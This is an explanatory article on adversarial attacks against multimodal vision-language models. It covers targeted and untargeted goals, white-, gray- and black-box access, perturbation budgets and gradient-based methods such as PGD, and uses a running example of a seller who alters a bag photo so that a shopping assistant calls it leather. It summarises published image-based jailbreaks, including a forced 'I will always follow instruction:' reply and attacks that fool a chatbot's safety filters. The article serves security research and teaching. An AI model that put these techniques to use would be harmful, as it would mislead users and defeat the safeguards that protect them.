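# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on multimodal AI, and how much the attacker must know

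## What an adversarial attack on a multimodal model is

An adversarial attack on an AI model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes the model respond wrongly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They first studied such attacks on spam filters and, from about 2013, on neural networks that sort pictures into fixed categories. A multimodal model takes several kinds of input together, such as a photograph and a question about it, so an attacker can alter the photograph and leave the question unchanged. Many of these models answer in free text, so the wrong answer can be anything a sentence can express.

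Adversarial attacks differ in their goal and in how much the attacker knows about the model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the output matches one the attacker chose beforehand. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An attacker with black-box access knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and read outputs.

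An online marketplace might have a shopping assistant that answers buyers' questions about the photos sellers upload. The assistant runs on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. When a buyer asks what one seller's plain canvas bag is made of, the assistant answers "canvas". The seller would earn more if it answered "leather", and the seller controls the photo. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attackers in this position (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). They are third parties who control material that a model takes in, and their victim is often the model's own user. The taxonomy lists recommending fraudulent products among the possible abuses. It describes attacks that use planted instructions, but an altered photo need not contain any instruction that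 a person could read.

### From photo to answer

A computer stores a colour photo as three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Suppose the assistant first shrinks every photo to 336 by 336 pixels, a common input size for VLMs. The seller's photo is then a list of 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 numbers.

These go into the vision encoder, a neural network that turns an image into vectors the language model can use. A typical encoder divides the photo into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, 576 of them here, and computes a vector for each square that also takes the other squares into account. Many VLMs use an encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021, or from a later model of the same type. OpenAI trained the two networks jointly on images and captions so that an image and its caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. The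 vector that represents an image or a text is called its embedding. The seller's photo should have an embedding close to that of "a canvas bag" and further from that of "a leather handbag". A change to the photo that moves its embedding towards that of "a leather handbag" will often also alter what reaches every later component.

A connector, usually a small network of one or two layers, then converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors and the buyer's question as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), adds one token to the answer and repeats. In this layout the language model does not receive the pixels, so an error in the encoder's vectors reaches it uncorrected. The layout fits openly published VLMs best. Some developers train a single network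 on images and text together, and companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish their designs.

Attackers have found similar weaknesses in the encoders that models use for sound and video. Vassilev and colleagues cite a targeted attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner on speech recognition. Carlini and Wagner could make a recording that closely resembled an existing one but that the model transcribed as any text they chose. In video, some attackers alter a few frames and others alter all of them.

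Most of the evidence that Vassilev and colleagues review suggests that a second kind of input does not protect a model well, even though text can contradict a doctored image. Some papers did find that multimodal models resist attacks somewhat better. Others found that altering a single input can compromise the model even when the other inputs are intact, and that combining modalities and training on clean data does not seem to make a model more robust. Researchers have also built attacks that alter several inputs at once.

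### The altered input and its budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed specifically to force errors from a machine learning system. NIST's glossary adds that the attacker alters the input at deployment time, after training. This excludes poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

Authors also differ over what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues note that many require the model to have classified the original input correctly, while some require only that its answer changes. The choice affects reported success rates. If any wrong answer counts, every photo the model already got wrong is a success for the attacker.

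The seller could also get the answer "leather" by uploading a photo of a different bag, but that would reveal nothing about the model. Researchers therefore limit how much the attacker may change the input. This limit is usually written D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, D measures the distance between them, and ε is the perturbation budget. For images, D is most often the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every one of the 338,688 numbers by up to ε.

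Papers usually write the budget as a fraction of 255. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the pixel range, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. At 16/255, about 6%, the same value may range from 104 to 136. Most people will not notice the smaller change in a detailed photo, but the larger one can show as faint grain on a smooth background.

Percentages in this literature are not always comparable, because budgets measure different things. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) attacked a network that recognises handwritten digits and made it output the digit they wanted in 97% of cases, changing 4.02% of the input features on average. The 4.02% is the share of features changed, whereas the 3% in a budget of 8/255 is how far each feature may change.

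A per-pixel cap also poorly reflects the limits on the seller. Buyers don't have the original photo to compare, so the seller can alter it as long as it still looks like a decent picture of a bag. The standard set-up is also too generous to the attacker, because it lets them set the model's input pixel by pixel, whereas a marketplace that shrinks and compresses uploads will disturb a carefully computed pattern. Carlini and colleagues concede that such caps are "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They defend them because they are precise, and because a model that fails under a small cap will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. However, a model that withstands attacks within the cap may still fail against attacks outside it.

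### How an attacker finds the change

With a budget of 8/255, each number in the photo can take up to 17 values, so there are about 17 to the power of 338,688 permitted photos. That number has more than 400,000 digits. There are too many photos to try one by one, and random noise of this size usually doesn't change the model's answer, so the attacker needs to know which way to change each number.

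The attacker measures progress with the loss, a number that expresses how far the model's output is from a given answer. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer. If the assistant gives "leather" a probability of 2%, the loss for "leather" is 3.9; at 90% it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel value, how the loss would change if that value increased slightly. Developers compute gradients during training to adjust the weights. As Papernot and colleagues explain, the attacker runs much the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

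Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in small steps:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_k),\, y^{*})\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the photo after $k$ steps, $f$ is the model, $y^{*}$ is the answer the attacker wants, $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each step changes every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that makes $y^{*}$ more probable. The operation $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. For a pixel that starts at 120, with a step of 2 and a budget of 8, four increases raise the value to 128. A fifth raises it to 130, and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ brings it back to 128. In an untargeted attack, the correct answer replaces $y^{*}$ and the minus sign becomes a plus, so the steps make the correct answer less probable.

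To explain why changes this small have any effect, Papernot and colleagues point to the limits of what a network can learn from a finite training set, and to the fact that most components of a neural network are close to linear. To see why linearity matters, suppose that a score is a weighted sum of all 338,688 pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise of ±8/255 shifts the score by about 0.2, because most of the contributions cancel. If the attacker instead gives each change the same sign as its weight, the contributions all add up and the score shifts by 106. A real VLM is not a weighted sum, and its gradient is accurate only near the current photo, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Vassilev and colleagues report another explanation, that models rely on features of the data that do not align with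 human perception.

Some attackers pose the problem the other way round. Papernot and colleagues fix the output and look for the smallest change that produces it:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) = y^{*}$$

This kind of attack measures how large a change was needed, while PGD measures how often a change of a given size is enough.

Both methods suit images better than text. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 3%, but has to alter text by swapping whole words or characters. Developers who add image input to a language model therefore also give attackers an input they can adjust smoothly using gradients. Computing those gradients exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker without the weights has to work on another model or learn from the victim model's replies.

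### What a threat model states

Suppose the marketplace announces that its assistant withstands adversarial photos. A critic could refute this within a minute by uploading a picture of a different bag, and the marketplace could dismiss any serious attack by replying that it never meant that kind. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a problem of falsifiability. A scientific claim needs some possible experiment that would contradict it. Without a threat model, claims about defences often have no such experiment or only a trivial one.

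A threat model states the attacker's assumed goal, knowledge and capabilities. For example, the marketplace might claim that an attacker who has the weights (knowledge) and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 (capability) cannot make the assistant answer "leather" (goal) for more than 1% of canvas bags. Anyone with the model and a set of photos can then try to prove the claim wrong. An attack that succeeds only with changes of up to 16/255 would not refute it, though buyers may still want to know about that attack. Capabilities need some limit because an attacker without one could alter the model's weights directly instead of changing a photo.

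With the budget fixed, robustness has a mathematical definition. A common one, which Carlini and colleagues give, is the loss that the worst permitted change produces, averaged over inputs x with correct answers y:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The search for a maximum separates an adversarial attack from ordinary testing. A system that fails on one random input in a billion has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a test on a million random inputs, but an attacker may still find the failing input by searching for it. Researchers usually can't compute the maximum exactly for large networks, so they estimate it by running attacks. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

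### Where the categories come from

The vocabulary is older than multimodal models, and the meaning of "targeted" has changed. In 2004, researchers showed that spammers could get past simple statistical filters by adjusting their messages. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) set out a broader scheme, with network intrusion detectors as its main example. It classifies attacks by whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only probes the system, and by whether the attack lets intrusions through or causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. It also places each attack on a scale from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted attack in this scheme focuses on a particular input, such as getting one specific exploit past the detector, whereas an indiscriminate attacker would be satisfied with any exploit. A seller who needs one particular photo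 misclassified, and will accept any wrong label, would be running a targeted attack in the 2006 sense but an untargeted one in today's.

Barreno and three of the co-authors expanded the scheme in 2010. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov adopted its division between tampering with training data and exploiting a trained classifier. According to Vassilev and colleagues, groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently discovered in 2013 that an attacker could use gradients to compute adversarial examples against a trained model. Biggio's group considered classifiers with only two classes, malicious and benign. Such a classifier can give only one wrong answer for any input, so today's distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks doesn't apply. Szegedy's group worked on image classifiers with many classes and chose the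 wrong class in advance. In one case, a barely altered picture of a vehicle was classified as an ostrich.

Papernot and colleagues charted attacks along two axes, the attacker's goals and the attacker's knowledge. The chart has four goals and five levels of knowledge, which range from an attacker who has the training data and the weights to one who has only collected some inputs with their outputs. They counted knowledge as one of the attacker's capabilities. Carlini and colleagues listed it separately, which gives the three-part threat model of goals, capabilities and knowledge now in common use.

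NIST has since turned this vocabulary into a public reference. The first edition appeared in January 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* (2025), and the March 2025 edition has a longer section on generative AI. Attacks on VLMs don't fit neatly into its categories. The taxonomy puts computed changes to images under predictive AI, as "evasion", while its generative section deals mainly with poisoning and malicious prompts. The seller's photo has elements of both. Vassilev and colleagues, who wrote the taxonomy, call the resilience of multimodal models an open challenge. NIST's web page for the taxonomy shows no later edition, only a corrected file from April 2025 and a June 2025 note about an error on one page.

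Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of attack, shown here for the canvas bag. Gray-box access, where the attacker knows only part of the model, such as the vision encoder but not the language model, falls between the two columns.

| | White-box: the seller has the assistant's weights | Black-box: the seller can only upload photos and read replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted:** any wrong answer will do | The seller follows the model's gradients until the assistant no longer answers "canvas". The new answer may be "paper" or "a sleeping dog". | The seller uploads one altered photo after another and keeps the first that draws any answer other than "canvas". |
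| **Targeted:** the answer must be "leather" | The seller follows the gradients until the assistant answers "leather". | The seller alters the photo on a public vision encoder until its embedding resembles that of a leather handbag, then uploads it and checks whether the assistant answers "leather". |

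## Untargeted and targeted goals

For a model that picks one label from a fixed list, each goal fits into a short formula. Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to an input x, y the correct label, and t a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. Carlini and colleagues define the two goals as follows, and Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, do the same:

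$$\text{untargeted: } f(x') \neq y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } f(x') = t, \ \text{ with } t \neq y$$

In both cases x′ must also stay within the perturbation budget.

The attacker has to choose the target t before the attack. Otherwise the attacker could call any wrong answer the target afterwards, and the targeted goal would be the same as the untargeted one.

### Why the untargeted goal is never harder

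Suppose an altered photo draws the label t. Because t is a wrong label, the photo has also drawn a wrong label, which is all that an untargeted attack requires. Every targeted success is therefore an untargeted success as well. If $T_t$ is the set of permitted photos that draw the label t, and $U$ is the set of permitted photos that draw any wrong label, then

$$T_t \subseteq U = \bigcup_{s \neq y} T_s$$

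The set $U$ contains the successful photos for every wrong label $s$, so it is at least as large as the set for any single wrong label. The untargeted goal is therefore at least as easy as a targeted one when the photo, model and budget are the same.

The same holds for the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, often less accurate way of running a targeted attack for every wrong label and keeping the closest result. If $d_s$ is the smallest change that produces the label s, the smallest change that produces any error is

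$$d_U = \min_{s \neq y} d_s$$

Carlini and Wagner compared how much targeted and untargeted attacks changed photos to fool Inception v3, a network that sorts photos into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a public image collection. An untargeted attacker can use the nearest of 999 wrong labels. They measured change as the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The average change was 0.32 for the untargeted goal, 0.96 for an average target and 2.22 for the least likely target. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the easiest target took a change of 0.17, an average one 0.33 and the hardest 0.51. With ten classes, the hardest target thus took a change three times as large as the easiest, while with 1,000 classes the least likely target took one about seven times as large as an arbitrary error. The networks and photos differed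 too, so the number of classes may not explain the whole difference.

Their attack reached all of these goals in 100% of cases. On ImageNet, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient, always produced some error, but it reached an average target in only 2% of cases and never reached the least likely one. The harder goal requires a larger change even with a strong method, and a weak method may not reach it at all. A high untargeted success rate is therefore poor evidence that the same method could make the assistant answer "leather".

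With only two labels, such as a malware detector's "malicious" and "benign", each input has only one possible wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted goals are the same. The direction of the error can still matter. Carlini and colleagues point out that defenders may care only about attacks that make malicious programs look benign.

Any photo that makes the model give a chosen wrong label also meets the untargeted goal, but a particular untargeted algorithm may fail to find such a photo even when one exists within the budget. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct label, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another one. Suppose an untargeted attack lowers the probability of "canvas" from 90% to 20% and spreads the remaining 80% evenly over ten other materials. The attack fails because each of them gets only 8%, which leaves "canvas" as the most probable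 answer. An attack that put the same effort into "leather" alone might have succeeded. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend trying both kinds of attack, and note that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack.

Reported success rates can also appear to contradict the inclusion, because researchers calculate them differently. Dong and colleagues compute the untargeted rate only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack, but compute the targeted rate over all images. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 photos correctly, and an attack steers 50 of those 80 to the target, leaves the other 30 correct, and also steers the 20 misclassified photos to the target. The targeted rate is then 70 out of 100, or 70%, which is higher than the untargeted rate of 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, even though the targeted goal is harder.

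### Papernot's four goals

Papernot and colleagues divided the attacker's goals into four. The mildest is confidence reduction, which means making the model less sure of its answer. If the probability of "canvas" falls from 95% to 55%, the assistant still answers "canvas", so the attack satisfies neither formula above. It could still do damage if the marketplace sent every answer below 60% to a human reviewer, since an attacker could then overload the reviewers with ordinary photos. The next goal, misclassification, is to get any label other than the original, which is now called an untargeted attack.

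They then distinguish two goals that both involve a chosen label. In targeted misclassification, the attacker needs any input that the model assigns to the target class, and can create it from scratch. Their example is a pattern of speckles that a network classifies as a digit. In source/target misclassification, the attacker must start from a specific input, such as an existing picture of a digit, and make the network classify it as a different digit. Anyone who can do this can also produce some input with the target label, so source/target misclassification is at least as hard. The seller needs source/target misclassification because the photo must still show the seller's bag.

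The freer goal covers what Nguyen and colleagues named fooling images, which Papernot and colleagues cite. One is a picture full of noise that a network labels a television with high confidence, although people can't recognise anything in it. Such an image has no original, so there is no distance D(x, x′) to limit and no source class to serve as y. The inclusion argument applies only if one adds an answer such as "nothing recognisable" and treats it as correct. Carlini and colleagues use "targeted attack" for the source/target version, which the formula at the start of this section also describes.

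### Targets in free text

Let f(x′, q) be the text with which a VLM answers a question q about a photo x′. If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 90 possible answers of 20 tokens. The formula f(x′) ≠ y is of little use here, because "canvas", "It's canvas" and "The bag appears to be cotton canvas" are different strings and all correct. An attack that merely changed the wording would count as a success. The single label y therefore has to become a set C of acceptable answers, and the target t a set T of answers that would satisfy the attacker:

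$$\text{untargeted: } f(x', q) \notin C \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } f(x', q) \in T, \ \text{ with } T \cap C = \varnothing$$

The last condition requires that no answer is in both T and C. If it holds, every answer in T is outside C, so the proof carries over. The proof also covers models that choose their words partly at random and so may answer the same question differently each time. For these models, the probability of an answer in T is at most the probability of an answer outside C.

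In captioning, the two goals can differ widely. Suppose the photo shows the canvas bag on a wooden chair, and the attacker wants the caption "a leather handbag in a shop window". Only a tiny share of all possible strings are acceptable captions, so an untargeted attacker succeeds with almost any string, including "a sleeping dog" and gibberish. The targeted attacker needs that one description or something close to it. Someone has to decide which strings belong to C and T, and this choice affects the success rate.

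How hard the targeted goal is depends mostly on how T is drawn. Four kinds of target are common:

| Kind of target | The attack succeeds if | Example for the canvas bag |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | the answer contains the chosen words | "This bag is full-grain leather." |
| Meaning | the answer expresses the chosen statement in any words | "Leather, by the look of it." |
| Concept | the chosen thing appears in the answer, whatever else the answer contains | "A brown leather bag next to a dog." |
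| Behaviour | the answer has a chosen property, whatever its content | an answer that never ends |

*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes published attacks that fit each row. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used an altered image to force a chosen sentence into the model's first reply, such as one beginning "I will always follow instruction:". The sentence stays in the conversation and is processed again as the model's own output, which undermines its safety behaviour in later turns. The wording matters because the model has to act on it later. The attackers could still paraphrase the sentence to make it less conspicuous, in which case the target is a meaning rather than an exact string.

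Zhao and colleagues targeted a meaning by altering images so that their embeddings matched those of a chosen text. Jang and colleagues' method, Replace-then-Perturb, substitutes one object in a scene and leaves the others recognisable, so that the model reasons wrongly about that object alone. This goal is stricter than the one in the concept row because the rest of the answer also has to stay right.

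The targets in the first three rows get progressively looser. An answer that contains the exact sentence about leather also expresses its meaning, and an answer with that meaning also mentions leather. For a fixed set of altered photos, the success rate can therefore only stay the same or rise as the target loosens. "Targeted success" may refer to very different tasks in different papers.

Attacks that target a behaviour don't fit into this order. Gao and colleagues computed "verbose images", which suppress the marker a model produces to end its answer, so the model keeps writing and uses up computing time. Stop Reasoning, an attack by Wang and colleagues, steers the model towards a template that omits the step-by-step reasoning it would otherwise write out. Neither attack requires a false statement. An endless answer may well begin with "The bag is canvas" and go on to describe the stitching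 correctly. It then belongs to both T and C, and the proof no longer applies. The verbose images attack fits the definition of a targeted attack, with a behaviour as its target, because the attacker chose the endless answer beforehand and would get nothing from a short wrong one. Ye and colleagues, however, classify it as untargeted.

### Hard cases

An attacker who wants to get an unsafe image past a moderation filter has a targeted goal, since the filter must label the image "safe". If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", this is the same as the untargeted goal, as it is for malware. The two goals differ for a VLM that sorts images into "safe", "violence", "nudity" and "gambling". An attack that moves a violent picture from "violence" to "gambling" succeeds as an untargeted attack, but the platform still blocks the picture. The goals coincide again if success is judged only by the platform's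 decision to block or publish. A claim about such a filter therefore needs to state whether it concerns the label or the decision.

A jailbreak is an attack that makes a model produce content it should refuse to produce. The attacker wants the model to comply but usually doesn't specify the exact text of its response. Ye and colleagues use "jailbreak" as a third label alongside "targeted" and "untargeted", because jailbreaks aim to get around the model's safety mechanisms and many need only a cleverly worded request, not a computed change to the input. However, their overview of published attacks also marks most jailbreaks as untargeted, so the three labels overlap.

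A jailbreak is a targeted attack on a behaviour, because the attacker needs a reply that complies with the request. It can also be described as untargeted if the correct response to a dangerous request is a refusal, since C then contains all refusals and a jailbreak produces something outside C. However, a recipe for soup is also outside C, and it would be useless to someone who wanted instructions for a weapon. The replies that comply are a much smaller set, and the attack is untargeted only in the sense that the attacker doesn't care how the reply is worded.

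A jailbreak's computation can have a narrower target than the attack as a whole. In their survey, Ye and colleagues describe an attack by Ying and colleagues that computes a change to an image from a collection of sentences unrelated to any particular request. The algorithm optimises for particular strings because it can compute gradients for them, but the attackers want the model to respond favourably to whatever they ask, and they judge success by its behaviour. In Jailbreak in Pieces, also covered in the survey, the attacker alters an image until its embedding is close to that of a dangerous object, and adds a harmless-looking request such as "teach me how to make these things". Ye and colleagues classify both attacks as untargeted, although the second aims the image at a chosen embedding.

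Sometimes the attacker wants the model to overlook something and get everything else right. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, altered photos to protect the privacy of the people who share them. The user marks a region of the photo, and the altered photo should prevent a VLM from describing that region while it still describes the rest. They contrast this with attacks that force a fixed output and with attacks that make the whole answer wrong. For each question t and each text r that describes the hidden region, they write the aim as

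$$\min_{\delta}\ L\big(M(x,t),\, M(x+\delta,t)\big) \;-\; \lambda\, L\big(M(x+\delta,t),\, r\big)$$

Here M is the VLM, δ is the change to the photo, and L measures how far apart two texts are in meaning. The first term keeps the new answer close to the original, the second moves it away from any description of the hidden region, and λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the attack works on the vision encoder alone instead of optimising this formula directly. It reduces the weights that determine how much the squares in the marked region contribute to the vectors of the other squares. The strongest version also shrinks the information the marked squares pass on.

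The method was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photos and three openly published VLMs. Before the attack, the models detected the marked object in every photo. Afterwards, when asked whether the object was in the image, LLaVA detected it in 1.7% of cases, BLIP-2 in 6.1% and InstructBLIP in 10.5%. These tests did not limit the size of the perturbation. With a cap of 20/255, which is higher than most attackers use, BLIP-2 still detected 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6%.

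The evidence that the rest of the description stayed intact is weaker. On a common measure of text similarity with a maximum score of 1, captions before and after the attack scored 0.51 for LLaVA and 0.30 for the other two models. Some drop in similarity is inevitable because the hidden regions filled more than 60% of the average photo. But an average similarity score can't show whether the model described the remaining part correctly.

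An attack that hides a dog in a photo from the model is targeted, because the attacker decided beforehand what should disappear. Whether it also achieves the untargeted goal depends on the question. If someone asks whether there is a dog in the photo, "no" is the only wrong answer and also the one the attacker wants, so the two goals coincide. If someone asks for a description, the attacker wants "a bench under a tree", which is true but incomplete. If a description may leave out the dog, this answer is acceptable and belongs to C, so the attack achieves the targeted goal but not the untargeted one.

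A target that partly describes the original image causes a similar problem. In one variant of the *VIP* attack, LLaVA replaced the hidden objects with related ones, and Brachemi Meftah and colleagues give hen and bird as an example. If a photo shows a hen, the answer "bird" is less precise but true, so an attacker who had chosen "bird" as the target might succeed without changing the image. The same could happen with a photo of a canvas bag with leather handles if the test for success only checks for the word "leather".

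Carlini and Wagner ran into a simple version of this problem when they made a digit classifier label an entirely black image as each of the ten digits. They didn't have to change anything for the digit 1, because the classifier already labeled the image as a 1. A tester can correct for such cases by first applying the success rule to the unaltered photos. If 12% of the unaltered photos and 40% of the altered ones get an answer that counts as "leather", the attack has added 28 percentage points. Choosing targets unrelated to the photos also helps, though it excludes realistic cases, such as a seller who wants "leather" for a bag that is only partly leather.

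### Other meanings of "targeted"

Security researchers also use "targeted" for attacks on particular victims or inputs, as Barreno and colleagues did in 2006. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) gives the example of a specific spam email that a filter accepts as legitimate. NIST uses "targeted poisoning" in the same sense, for poisoning that makes the model err on a few chosen inputs.

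*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) kept the term "attack specificity" for which samples or users the attacker wants to affect, and introduced "error specificity" for which wrong label the attacker wants. Attack specificity can be targeted or indiscriminate, and error specificity can be specific or generic. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) makes the same distinction and warns that using "targeted" for specific errors can cause confusion. Most later researchers, including those who attack VLMs, used the word that way anyway. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, lists the two properties in separate columns.

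An attack can be specific or generic about the sample and about the error, and all four combinations are possible. The seller wants the assistant to give one particular wrong answer about one photo, so both are specific. A rival who wants the assistant to say anything false about that photo is specific only about the sample. A leather manufacturer who wants the assistant to call every bag "leather" is specific only about the error. A vandal who wants it to be wrong about as many photos as possible is specific about neither. In today's sense, "targeted" means specific about the error, which covers the seller and the manufacturer, while the older sense means specific about the sample and covers the seller and the rival.

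Muñoz-González and colleagues show how an attacker can combine the two properties by poisoning the training data. The attacker chooses the label that the trained model should give each example in a set, then tampers with the training data to bring the model's answers closer to those labels. The chosen labels are wrong for the intended victims but can be correct for everyone else, so that the system keeps working normally for other users.

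Nor is "targeted" the opposite of "universal". A universal perturbation is one change that works on many inputs, and it can serve either goal. A seller with 500 canvas bags might want one faint pattern that makes the assistant answer "leather" when added to any of the 500 photos:

$$f(x + \delta) = t \quad \text{for most photos } x$$

The pattern δ would be both universal and targeted. An attacker who wanted only f(x + δ) ≠ y on most photos would be looking for a universal, untargeted pattern.

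An attack on a VLM can also be universal across questions, so that one altered photo misleads the model whatever the buyer asks. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues cite CroPA, by Luo and colleagues, as a targeted attack of this kind and QAVA, by Zhang and colleagues, as an untargeted one. Ye and colleagues list CroPA under both goals. CroPA adjusts the prompts along with the image so that the attack keeps working when the text changes. QAVA samples random questions and alters the image until the output of the component that links the vision encoder to the language model is far from what it was for the clean image.

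## How much the attacker knows: white-box, gray-box and black-box access

To get the answer "leather", the seller has to work out which pixel values to change, and how they do that depends on what they know about the assistant. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the system's replies reveal. Gray-box attackers are in between, and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights, or have the weights but not the training data.

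These definitions fit VLMs loosely. Many developers publish a VLM's weights but not its training data, so an attacker who downloads one strictly has gray-box knowledge under the taxonomy. But this attacker can still run PGD, because the gradient of the loss can be computed from the weights without the training data. In their section on white-box evasion, Vassilev and colleagues require only knowledge of the architecture and parameters, which fits such cases better. The taxonomy's chapter on generative AI has no section on attackers' knowledge.

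The taxonomy also treats the ability to send queries as a capability, separate from knowledge. "Black-box" therefore covers both a seller who never sees a reply before the attack and one who sends thousands of photos and reads a probability for each.

### A ladder of access

The differences are easier to see if one asks what the attacker can compute. The table goes from the least access to the most.

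| What the seller has | What the seller can compute |
|---|---|
| No contact with the assistant before the attack | Gradients on some other model, in the hope that the photo also fools the assistant |
| The assistant's text answers | A score for how close each answer comes to "leather" |
| Text answers with token probabilities | The loss for "leather" on each photo sent, if the reply includes that token |
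| The assistant's vision encoder | Exact gradients of the encoder's vectors, but not the effect of those vectors on the answer |
| All the weights | The exact gradient of the loss, for any question |
| All the weights and the defence | The exact gradient with the defence included |

The order is not strict. One seller may know the encoder but be unable to send test photos, while another can send as many as they like but knows nothing about the encoder. Attackers also combine kinds of access. For instance, they may craft a photo on a public model and then use the victim model's replies to improve it.

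Text answers give little guidance on small changes. If the assistant answers "canvas" both before and after the seller brightens a few pixels, the seller can't tell whether the change helped. Token probabilities can reveal it. If the probability of "leather" rises from 2.0% to 2.1%, the loss falls from 3.91 to 3.86, and the seller keeps the change. The seller could even reconstruct the gradient this way, one pixel value at a time:

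$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_i) - L(x)}{h}$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss for "leather" on photo $x$, and $h\,e_i$ is a small change $h$ to pixel value $i$ alone. With 338,688 pixel values, estimating one gradient this way takes 338,689 queries, and 20 steps of PGD take almost 6.8 million. Query attacks therefore use far fewer random changes, which makes the estimate less accurate. An attacker with the weights gets the exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

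A seller who holds only the vision encoder can compute part of the gradient. Let $v = I(x)$ be the vectors that the encoder $I$ produces. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L = J_I(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

The matrix $J_I(x)$ describes how each number in $v$ changes with each pixel value, and the encoder is enough to compute it. The other factor, $\nabla_v L$, describes how the loss changes with $v$. It depends on the connector and the language model, which the seller doesn't have, so they have to choose their own objective for the vectors. The seller could move the vectors towards those of a photo of a leather handbag, or away from their original values.

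*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents VT-Attack, an untargeted method that changes the vectors an image encoder produces, breaks up the clusters that vectors from the same object form, and makes the image's embedding less similar to that of its caption. The method uses neither a question nor a language model, so the same altered photo can mislead several vision-language models (VLMs) that share an encoder. Such sharing was common among early open models. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 openly published VLMs that attackers often use, of which five have the encoder EVA ViT-g and another four have CLIP's ViT-L.

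An attacker with the most knowledge also knows the defence. Suppose the marketplace blurs every photo before the model sees it. A seller who has the model's weights but doesn't know about the blur may compute a pattern that the blur removes. If they know about it, they can include the blur in the calculation and look for a pattern that survives. Vassilev and colleagues count this knowledge as part of white-box access, much as cryptographers assume under Kerckhoffs's principle that an opponent knows everything except the key. Defences don't always stay secret. Liu and colleagues describe an attack on Google's chatbot Bard in which the attackers identified two of its filters, a face detector and a toxicity detector, and fooled those as well.

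### Conflicting labels

Researchers disagree about which level of access each label describes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) crafted images on CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, and improved them using the victim models' text answers. They say their attacker has only black-box access.

Liu and colleagues classify the same attack as gray-box. They count a surrogate with a similar structure and function as partial knowledge, and say black-box attackers can only query the model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, reverse these labels. They call query attacks gray-box because the model's replies give the attacker information about it, and transfer attacks black-box because the attacker gets no information from the victim model. They acknowledge that this departs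 from traditional taxonomies. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, list the attack by Zhao and colleagues under both labels.

Researchers disagree less about what to call access to the encoder. Wang and colleagues call it gray-box, as do most of the surveys. But *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box (or gray-box)" for any attacker with limited information, including one who knows some of the weights.

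| | Crafting the photo on a surrogate | Using the victim model's replies | Holding the victim model's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Black-box | Black-box | Gray-box |
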